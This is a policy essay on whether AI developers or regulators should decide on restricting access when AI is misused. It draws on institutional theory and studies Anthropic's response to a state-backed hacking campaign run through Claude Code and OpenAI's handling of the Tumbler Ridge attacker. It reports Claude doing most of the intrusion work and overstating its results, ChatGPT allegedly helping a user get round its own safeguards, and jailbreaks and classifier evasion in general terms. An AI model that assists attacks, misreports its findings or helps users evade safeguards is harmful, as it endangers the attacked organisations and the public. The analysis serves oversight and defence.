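# Developers or regulators: who responds better when AI is being misused

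## What is being compared, and by what method

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and also run the services through which people use them. A model that can help an engineer find weak points in a company's network can also help an intruder find them. Suspicion that someone is using a model to carry out an attack usually comes from automated monitoring, a victim's complaint or a tip from the police. Somebody then has to decide whether to stop the user, often before anyone knows who the user is or what they intend. The suspicion may be mistaken, since professional testers probe networks with the same methods as criminals. Waiting for certainty gives a real attacker more time, but acting at once may shut out a person who did nothing wrong.

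An access decision is a decision to grant, limit or withdraw the use of an AI capability. It might come from the developer, which is the company that trains the model and runs the service, or from an agency, which is a public body with legal power to order, forbid or license conduct. Developers make most access decisions today because the requests pass through their services, but that doesn't settle whether they should.

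A developer relies on safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous help. These include classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harms. A trust-and-safety team backs up the automated systems by detecting, investigating and stopping misuse.

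Most existing rules for advanced AI set out what a developer must do as its models become more capable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie stronger security and deployment controls to rising capability. The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a proxy for capability, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These rules contain little about who may obtain a given capability, and therefore little about who should take it away.

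### Three sizes of decision, and two moments for making it

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes an incident response framework for models already in use, with stages for preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the measures available under such a framework: restricting particular users, limiting how often they may use the model, removing a capability or feature, banning certain uses, and shutting down the model. Developers can combine these measures.

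The number of people affected matters more than the technical form of the measure in settling who should decide, because an institution well suited to closing one account may be badly suited to withdrawing a model. The smallest access decisions concern one user. The evidence is mostly in that user's account, and the developer can restore the account if the suspicion proves wrong. Middle-sized decisions concern a group, such as everyone in one country or everyone whose identity the developer has not checked. These decisions rest on a general belief about the group, and some of its members will almost certainly be harmless. The largest decisions concern everyone, as when a developer withdraws a model altogether. Withdrawal cuts off attackers along with every business, hospital and network defender that depends on the model, and it costs the developer revenue. O'Brien and colleagues treat harm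 to the company as one of the disincentives to such corrections.

Responses also differ in timing. A public body or a company can examine a model before release and block it, or somebody can respond while people are using it. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2009), in *Regulation (Agencies) Versus Litigation (Courts)*, explains a similar choice with medicine. Regulators can test every new drug before sale, and an unsafe drug sold to millions can do enormous harm, so the law relies mainly on approval in advance. Doctors could not seek approval for every procedure, so the law mostly deals with bad treatment afterwards, through malpractice suits. AI resembles both cases, because new models are few enough to test one by one, but users send far too many requests for anyone to approve each one.

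Posner adds that the case for control in advance grows with the size of the possible harm, because deterrence never works perfectly. Suppose that the threat of lawsuits prevents 99 percent of building collapses and the threat of punishment prevents only 10 percent of drug offences. The remaining 1 percent of collapses may still do more harm to society than all the remaining drug offences, which would justify building codes. The same argument applies to models that could help with a catastrophic attack. A response in real time is still needed, however. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* explains that assessments before release may miss some risks, and that later improvements, integrations and uses may introduce new ones.

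At either moment the decision-maker can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to act on real misuse or danger, and a false alarm is a restriction imposed where there was neither. Posner describes the harm of false alarms in general terms, observing that preventive rules burden much harmless activity, such as safe driving above the speed limit. A decision-maker who acts on weaker evidence will usually have fewer misses and more false alarms. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on how much harm each does, which requires a separate numerical comparison.

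### Why agreeing on the goal does not settle who decides

Hardly anyone disputes that AI models should not help criminals break into hospitals. In *Imperfect Alternatives*, the legal scholar Neil Komesar (1996) argues that agreeing on a goal does not settle which institution should pursue it, and that choosing the institution is as important as choosing the goal. His method, comparative institutional analysis, judges who should decide a matter by comparing how real, imperfect institutions would each handle it. In a later collection, *Understanding Global Governance* (Komesar, Maduro and colleagues, 2014), he imagines an oracle that carries out whatever goal people bring to it. If such an oracle existed, people would only need to discuss the goal. Real institutions do not simply carry out the goals they are given, and their results depend on who manages to influence them.

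Komesar and his co-author Miguel Poiares Maduro call the usual mistake "single institutionalism". A critic lists the real failings of the present arrangement, then assumes that another would do better without examining it nearly as closely. People on both sides of debates about AI misuse can make this mistake. One person points to a company that failed to act on a warning and concludes that the government should decide. Another points to an agency that took months to act and concludes that companies should decide. Neither examines how well the institution they prefer would respond.

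Some of the AI literature compares institutions carefully, but does not compare developers with regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, finds that developers are better placed than downstream users to assess dangerous capabilities and respond to them, since developers know how the model works and can retrain it. That is a good reason to put duties on developers, but it doesn't show whether they respond better than a competent agency would. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) considers who should have the last word when an AI system takes a consequential action inside a business. It concludes that strong control by the model's provider suits current business conditions less well than its defenders suppose, but it compares the provider with the organisation deploying the system.

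Komesar explains why institutions go wrong by looking at who participates in them. People take part in a decision when they have enough at stake to justify the effort and expense of learning about it and organising, and their stakes are rarely equal. In an example from Komesar and colleagues, a large manufacturer knows what safer products would cost, whether buyers would pay for them, how to weaken a regulation and what losing a lawsuit would mean. There are many buyers, each with little at stake. In the market they often cannot judge safety, so their purchases send the maker a weak signal. In politics they have little reason to follow a technical rule through the legislature and the agency. Courts may serve them somewhat better, since the people who appear there have suffered an injury, but only if the injury is large enough for a victim to sue over, and many small injuries may produce no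 lawsuit.

This is a bias in favour of a concentrated minority. In *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, Gregory Shaffer (2013) stresses that Komesar worries equally about the reverse, in which a majority disregards what its choices do to a few. Shaffer's example is American security policy after the attacks of September 2001, when the majority had good reason to want more safety and minorities felt the policies most severely. Both biases seem likely in access decisions. A developer has a large stake in every rule about its models and will watch each one closely, whereas the future victims of an attack do not yet know who they are. But after a frightening incident, a worried public may welcome restrictions on foreign users or security researchers, who would bear nearly all of the burden.

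Komesar also warns that institutions tend to get worse together, because the conditions that make one work badly, above all large numbers of people and information that is hard to obtain, usually impair the others too. An institution that works badly may therefore still be the best one available. Likewise, a company's poor handling of an ambiguous case may mainly show that the case was hard.

This theory leaves out the institutions most relevant to AI misuse. Komesar compares markets, political processes and courts as broad types, and Shaffer notes that he does not explicitly address administrative agencies or the different forms of private governance. Posner fills much of the gap on agencies, which specialise, employ large staffs and can act both before and after harm occurs. But agencies also face much heavier pressure from interest groups than courts do, have politically appointed heads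 whom legislators watch closely, and suffer from the usual problems of bureaucracy. Courts resist such pressure better, but they lack technical knowledge and cannot act until somebody brings a case, so they are poorly suited to making the initial response to an attack. Neither scheme includes anything like a trust-and-safety team. Shaffer's main argument is that the comparison is empty until someone studies how particular institutions behaved in particular circumstances, and this is especially true for a type of institution so new.

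### The ideal institution as a rival

The economist Harold Demsetz made a related complaint in a 1969 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). He wrote that economists were comparing "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", and he called this the nirvana approach. He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, so government or some other body outside the profit system should finance it. Demsetz replied that looking only at free enterprise could not show whether government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, compares the error to a skating judge watching only one of two contestants and awarding the prize to the other.

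Demsetz divided the error into three fallacies. The skating judge commits the "grass is greener" fallacy. The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat every shortfall from the ideal as waste, even where closing the gap would do more harm than good. A developer could catch more attackers by having staff read every conversation, but this would be expensive and invade users' privacy, so some attackers getting through does not by itself prove bad management. The "people could be different" fallacy is to suppose that people could act without ordinary human motives. Demsetz applied this to officials as well as businesses, and remarked that governments are probably averse to political risks. An official who expects to be blamed for an attack but not for an unnecessary shutdown has a reason to order the shutdown.

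This argument favours neither side, though free-market writers often use it, and listing the failures of regulators is not enough to justify company control. Even Demsetz applied it unevenly. Daniel Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, observes that in a 1967 article on property rights Demsetz counted the cost of putting common land under better rules but did not estimate the cost of converting it to private ownership, the solution he preferred. Demsetz did allow an ideal as a yardstick, provided that the analyst measures every real alternative against it. For access decisions, the ideal would be an institution that stops every attack immediately and never restricts an innocent user. Developers and agencies both fall short of it, so a useful comparison asks how far each falls short, and whether by letting attacks continue or by restricting innocent users.

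### The missing common measure

Critics can object that such a comparison has no common unit. If the developer acts six hours sooner but the agency is less tempted by revenue, the two advantages can't be measured on the same scale. Shaffer, who admires the method, concedes that this makes it hard to conclude which institution is better. Economists have had a partial answer since Ronald Coase, who compared arrangements by their transaction costs. But as Cole shows, other scholars might prefer to judge institutions by how they treat the worst-off, or by what they enable people to do and be, and these standards may give different results.

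Cole replies that scholars may reasonably choose different measures, and that readers can demand to know which one they are using. Sadie Blanchard (2018), in *The Limitations of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, goes further, asking scholars to fix their criteria in advance and apply the same standard of proof to each institution. Her example comes from disputes between foreign investors and states. Commentators often dismiss the claim that investment treaties attract investment because the evidence is inconclusive, yet accept with much less evidence the claim that the treaties discourage regulation.

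This reply does not supply the missing unit, and the objection still holds in close cases, but many comparisons don't need one. If one institution does at least as well on every criterion and better on some, there is no need to weigh the criteria against each other. If the criteria favor different institutions, a reader can at least see which criterion the conclusion depends on and openly disagree about its weight.

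Blanchard raises the further difficulty that institutions that look like rivals may depend on each other. An agency may be able to act only on what a developer's logs reveal, and a developer may report more readily when a law backs the request. *Who Can Say No* (2026) describes advanced AI as having no single centre of control, with several partly independent bodies each holding a power the others lack. Dividing an access decision between developers and regulators is therefore as much an option as giving it entirely to one of them.

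### Four criteria and what would count as evidence

Speed is the time between an institution receiving the first sign of misuse and a restriction taking effect. Dated incident reports, orders and court records can establish it. The date of an announcement is a poor substitute for the date a restriction took effect, because users may keep their access for days afterwards. Speed also includes the time taken to undo a mistaken restriction.

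Technical skill is the ability to tell real misuse from something that resembles it, and to choose a restriction that stops the misuse without stopping much else. Good evidence of it includes staff reproducing a reported jailbreak, outside experts confirming a diagnosis, and an attacker failing to return through a new account. Budgets and staff numbers are weaker evidence because they measure what an institution could do rather than what it has done.

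"Information" means what the decision-maker had when it decided, excluding anything that came out later. A developer normally has the conversations and the account records. An agency may have intelligence reports or complaints from victims that the developer never sees. The best evidence of what each had is records of who told whom, and when. Information is distinct from skill, since a team may have every message and misread them, and an agency's experts may understand an attack well but have no logs to examine.

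A public decision-maker is captured when it is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to regulate. The developer's equivalent is a conflict of interest, since it earns money from the customers it may have to cut off. Motives are hard to observe, so the evidence has to come from conduct. Treating similar cases differently in line with money or political favour is substantial evidence, as is reversing a decision after lobbying without any new facts. Internal documents that give the real reason are stronger evidence. A donation or a private meeting shows only that there was an opportunity for influence.

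Blanchard's demand for an even standard of proof applies to all four. Companies and agencies both publish accounts of their own successes and have reason to leave out the cases they missed. A company's claim that it acted within hours therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a regulator's claim that its order worked.

An institution could do well on all four criteria and still have no right to decide. Legitimacy concerns the source of its authority over the people it binds. An agency can usually point to a statute passed by elected legislators, while a developer points to terms of service that its users accepted but that third parties whom an attack might harm did not. The right of appeal concerns whether someone a decision goes against learns the reason, gets a hearing from a person who did not make the original decision, and can regain access soon enough for it to matter. Posner notes that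 parties can generally appeal an American agency's rulings to the courts. A user whose account a company has closed may be able to appeal only to that company.

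## Anthropic's response to a hacking campaign run through Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025, an automated monitoring system at Anthropic flagged activity on Claude, the company's AI model. Staff investigated and found a group of hackers using Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run software by itself, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Nearly all public information about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and from staff who later answered questions about it.

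The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into what Anthropic called a handful. They chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in between, at times carrying out several operations a second. It also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude.

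### From the alert to the bans

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the usual order of a response: staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it if they can, ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned. In this case, several of these steps happened at the same time.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous model capabilities, explained under oath how Anthropic detected the campaign, at a December 2025 hearing printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic runs classifiers that look for hacking, along with YARA rules, which are patterns that security staff write to recognise known malicious material. One of these systems immediately triggered a human investigation. Human review matters because an alert shows only that some activity resembles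 an attack.

The hackers used many accounts, so investigators had to work out which ones belonged to the group. Closing only the first account would have left the others running and warned the group that Anthropic had noticed. Investigators used technical traces from the network the group used to reach Claude, its choice of targets and its working hours to identify it. Klein told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday.

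Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during the ten-day investigation. A ban stops an attacker from using Claude but does not remove them from networks they have already entered, and there was evidence that this group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Only the victims could shut those intruders out, so Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities. Graham testified that the company also took steps to share technical traces of the attack with partners, including rival AI developers.

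Afterwards the company improved its hacking classifiers and began building systems to spot automated attacks earlier. It is hard to judge how much these changes achieved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the 2025 group's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. In one newer case, an attacker used an AI access key stolen from a business for roughly three weeks. Bans are a clumsy remedy in such a case because cancelling the key also cuts off the business.

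Graham put detection within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic's report gives no date for the first ban. The first account may have lost access within minutes or after several days, and the last one that investigators found may have stayed open for most of the ten days. That is a long time at the pace of this campaign. In one example from Anthropic, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a human needed two to ten minutes to review the work. In another, extracting and sorting a database took two to six hours. Even a very quick ban after the alert would have come too late for anyone already breached.

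At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, and Graham answered that a well-resourced group had worked hard to avoid it. Detection within two weeks may still compare well with what others could have managed. Anthropic credited the discovery to its own systems rather than a tip from an agency or a victim. But an intelligence service could have known earlier and kept quiet, so the case does not establish that public bodies missed the campaign.

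What public bodies did afterwards is also unclear. One subcommittee chairman asked Graham which division of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with the company, so that he could thank it, and Graham could not name one. Another member asked how much the department and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know.

The public learned of the campaign on 13 November 2025, about two months after the alert and seven weeks after the investigation ended. Anthropic had already banned the known accounts. The delay mattered most to organisations that had not received a private warning and had no reason to search their networks.

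### How sensitive to make a classifier

To speed up detection, Magaziner proposed instantly flagging requests for help finding one's own weaknesses, because the person asking might intend to exploit them. This rule would probably catch some attackers sooner, but it would also flag network defenders, who make the same request as part of their job.

A classifier of this kind typically scores each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. No threshold fully separates harmful requests from harmless ones because their scores overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

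Because attackers are rare, catching a few more of them can mean flagging many more harmless requests. In an invented example, a million requests about network security include 100 from attackers. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 70 of them and flags 1,000 harmless requests. At a lower threshold, it catches 95 and flags 20,000 harmless requests, which is 760 more false alarms for each additional catch. Even at the high threshold, about 14 of every 15 flagged requests are harmless, so a company that banned users on a flag alone would mostly ban the wrong people.

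The right threshold for flagging a request depends on what happens next. If the flag only sends the request to an investigator, as in September 2025, a false alarm takes staff time and the user may never know. If the system refuses to answer, a false alarm immediately denies a harmless user an answer, so the same threshold does more damage.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose which requests to block on Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous requests that could serve either attack or defence, such as one to find vulnerabilities. They also block what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch,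 and expected the refusals to frustrate users.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, the user gets an answer that was unlikely to do harm. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak reported so far for Fable 5 was minor in this sense, though it expected more serious ones to appear. By then it had added another classifier, which increases the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding.

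Anthropic limits the harm from these false alarms by telling the user about the block and passing the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A defender whose request is wrongly blocked gets a weaker answer, which is a much smaller loss than a closed account, so a cautious threshold is easier to justify. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't give the rate of false alarms or misses across Fable 5's ordinary traffic. Outsiders know that the company leans towards false alarms, but not how many it accepts for each miss it avoids.

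Some misuse only becomes visible across many conversations, so Anthropic also analyses patterns after the event. Investigators can look back only as far as the developer's stored conversations go. If a developer kept conversations for 30 days, investigators who noticed a campaign after two weeks could still read all of it. If they noticed after six weeks, the first twelve days would be gone, perhaps along with the only evidence of who the earliest victims were. Keeping records for longer would avoid this, but it would expose more of every innocent user's conversations to theft and legal demands.

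### What the counts of bans leave out

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for bans and appeals. The table compares the newest totals, from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with those for the previous half-year.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
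| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location and breaching the terms of service among the reasons for a ban, so the 11.4 million figure is not a count of attackers. A separate Anthropic study examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so the full number of hacking bans is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

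The reversals show only some of the false alarms. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between the two periods, either because Anthropic made more mistakes or because its reviewers became more willing to admit them. In the first half of 2026, users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Those who did not appeal presumably include many who deserved the ban and some who had done nothing wrong but opened an account elsewhere instead. The true number of mistaken bans could be well above 42,000.

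A banned user can appeal by logging in and completing a form. The Safeguards team, which also designs the detection systems that lead to bans, reviews the appeal. A different employee may handle the review, but the user has no assurance that anyone outside that team will consider it. Anthropic lets users banned from its consumer plans for violating the usage policy export their data.

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for January to June 2026 on government requests for user data, including 146 for content, and on the 126,597 child-safety reports that the company filed. It has no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI instead describes selected cases in threat reports. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers one from February 2026, in which the company announced bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance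 scammers and influence operations. Such reports show what kinds of misuse OpenAI finds, but not how often it bans the wrong person.

European law requires somewhat more. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* accompanies data on the company's content moderation, but only for users in the European Union. OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against a single item, so these data aren't comparable with Anthropic's totals. They do help show who currently makes access decisions, because OpenAI received no orders under that law from any member state's authorities during 2025, either to act against illegal content or to provide information. The moderation it reported there began with its own monitoring or with a notice from someone outside the company.

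None of these figures measures how much misuse went unnoticed. A company that catches 1,000 attackers out of 1,100 would publish the same number as one that catches 1,000 out of 100,000. The nearly eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans isn't good evidence of better detection either, since it could equally come from more users, more misuse or a campaign against accounts in unsupported countries. Estimating how much was missed requires different evidence, such as a close reading of randomly chosen conversations, or trials in which hired testers attempt misuse and the company counts how many attempts it catches.

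Gaps in monitoring sometimes come to light in other ways. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run contractor chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors may have done nothing wrong, but a filter that is off raises no alerts, so any misuse in those chats would have been less likely to end in a ban. Searching afterwards takes great effort. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search, though it looked for Claude models reaching the open internet during tests, not for misuse by customers. Legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows of one, so a company that searches less will have less to report.

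### Whether outsiders could check the account

Security researchers objected to the November 2025 report within days, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that these are traces such as the tools an intruder used or the computers the attack came from. Other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces. Without indicators, a company that Anthropic had not contacted could not tell whether the group had attacked it too. Murray pointed out that CISA and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign. On this point, public agencies had done more for unknown victims than the developer did.

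Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, added that the hackers used off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools detect. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* thought the report was mostly showing off. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but was concerned that outsiders did not know which tasks the AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Without those details, she thought, defenders would find it harder to prepare.

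Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release them publicly. There is a reasonable case for this, because attackers also read public reports and can replace any tools or addresses listed in them. The answer is weaker for a small manufacturer or local government office without such an agreement. It also does not answer Easterly's questions, since indicators would help a defender find an intrusion but would not show how much of it the AI had carried out.

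Independent confirmation could have settled more, but Congress did not provide it. SC Media noted that the security community normally looks for statements from government agencies and validation by third parties, and that victims may need time to finish their own investigations. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's report and the press coverage when it wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 26 November to request his testimony. Graham testified under oath in December, which gave him a strong reason to be accurate, but he was describing his own employer's investigation.

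The published evidence is too thin to establish how hard the hackers were to catch. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group had little reason to use a closely monitored American service when it could build something private, and suggested that this one wanted the world to notice. If she is right, catching it is weaker evidence that Anthropic could catch a group determined to stay hidden. But Graham testified that the hackers put effort into concealment, which is evidence against her view.

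Anthropic's report of September 2026 addresses some of the criticism. It includes indicators of compromise, and one of its cases, a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, can be partly checked against outside work. The operators compromised companies that run hotel wifi and used them to steal guests' data and deliver malware, a method Microsoft had described in its own report in July. Anthropic still chooses which cases to describe, and it presents them as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse.

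## OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, injured about 25 other people and killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

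The hackers in Anthropic's case relied on Claude for most of their work, so closing their accounts took away a tool. A person planning a shooting doesn't need a chatbot and may be just as dangerous after losing access to one. The developer therefore also has to decide whether to refer the user to the police. In June 2025, only OpenAI could make that decision, because no agency had seen the conversations.

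### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to law enforcement. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" in the information available to them.

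The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, described more disagreement. In its account, as summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police. The Peak adds that some of them believed she intended real violence and urged senior leaders to raise the alarm. According to CP24 (2026), OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral and decided against it.

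OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police, only after the shooting, an RCMP spokesman confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Particle.news reports that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the attack and did not mention the flagged conversations.

The police had information that OpenAI's reviewers probably did not. AFP reported that the attacker had a history of mental health problems and that officers had previously visited her home. The police didn't know about the conversations, and a referral would have let someone consider them alongside this history. Nobody has established whether the police would then have acted, or whether any action in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

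In principle, the police could have asked OpenAI for her data. OpenAI's policy (2026) is to disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Authorities made only 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in one case. Such requests are little help against an unknown attacker, because an officer must already suspect someone and have reason to think that person uses ChatGPT.

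### The referral rule and who applied it

OpenAI set its own threshold for going to the police. According to NDTV, the company described it as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI had published a similar rule in *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, two months after the ban. A small team trained on the company's usage policies reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban accounts, and if it found an imminent threat, OpenAI "may refer" the case to the police. The company did not refer users who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

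The word "imminent" suits an emergency in which officers need to reach someone tonight, but not a person who may act months later. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so reviewers could have applied the test correctly and still not reported the case. If so, the rule was more at fault than their judgment.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who made the final decision. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. According to the complaints described by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators, and chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. Kwon said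 that the investigators and the legal department report to him, that they set and apply the referral standards, and that public relations plays no role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

The right remedy depends on which account is true. If executives overruled trained investigators, a legal duty to report might have helped, but better training would not have. If the investigators themselves decided the case fell below the threshold, the company needed a better rule or more expert assessors.

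### What the ban achieved

After OpenAI banned the attacker's account, the attacker opened another, although the company had a system for recognising banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

Later reporting suggests that the ban barely interrupted her use of ChatGPT. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) reports an allegation that violent conversations continued in the months before the shooting. An American journalist who obtained some of the conversations had earlier reported that ChatGPT helped her get around its own safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers that reporting and the Canadian government's reaction.

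The ban may even have made her harder to track. Her new account carried no record of the June warning, so anyone reviewing it would have started without knowing about it. A referral would have given the police a lead that didn't depend on which account she used.

### What Canada demanded and what OpenAI changed

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa in late February 2026 and, according to The Logic, found its protocols lacking. He and three other ministers pressed the company for concrete changes, including direct contacts with the Canadian police. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary agreed to the contacts and promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting returning users and would periodically check the thresholds that trigger an automated flag.

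She also described a looser referral rule. Reviewers no longer need a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack to find a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June if it applied the new criteria. The company began this work with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so probably before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had rechecked older bans against the revised criteria, which might have brought this account back to the reviewers' attention in time.

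In April, the company strengthened its public wording. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, "we notify law enforcement"; the earlier version said "may". But OpenAI still decides what counts as imminent and credible. Its transparency page gives no total for referrals over threats of violence, so outsiders can't tell how much the new rule has changed what OpenAI does.

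Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### The lawsuits, the inquest and Bill C-34

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and students, teachers and others who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. British Columbia sued in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and damages to pay for its recovery efforts, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. These cases could reveal internal records that would settle who made the June decision.

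British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has ordered an inquest, a public hearing into the facts of the deaths. It will cover mental health services and the source of the guns. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Chief coroner declares inquest, though details are still scarce* reports that it will also cover how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police. Eby told the legislature that the inquest's timing depends on the police investigation and any prosecutions, according to West Coast Now's *Coroner’s Inquest Ordered Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* (2026). Particle.news' *B.C. Orders Coroner’s Inquest Into Tumbler Ridge Mass Shooting* reports that Baidwan has said he cannot compel OpenAI to take part because it is based in the United States.

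The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. The bill would require chatbot operators to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt others, and to direct the user to immediately available support services that offer human contact. According to the government's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would also issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP.

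The bill as introduced would not require companies to report incidents to the police. They would have to describe any protocol they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they use it, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also distinguishes between publishing a policy and having to report an incident. A company in OpenAI's position would therefore still decide whether to alert the police, but it would have official guidance, and the public could see how often it did so.

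That guidance may not come soon. Geist told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 31 of them to be made by a Commission that does not yet exist (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). As of 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

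### Should a company be judging threats to life?

Critics of OpenAI argue that a company should not make such judgments without a legal duty and trained assessors. OpenAI wrote and applied the rule itself, and after the deaths it announced that it would have reported the attacker under a newer version. In 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as trained on usage policies, which is different from being trained to tell a fantasy from a plan. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them.

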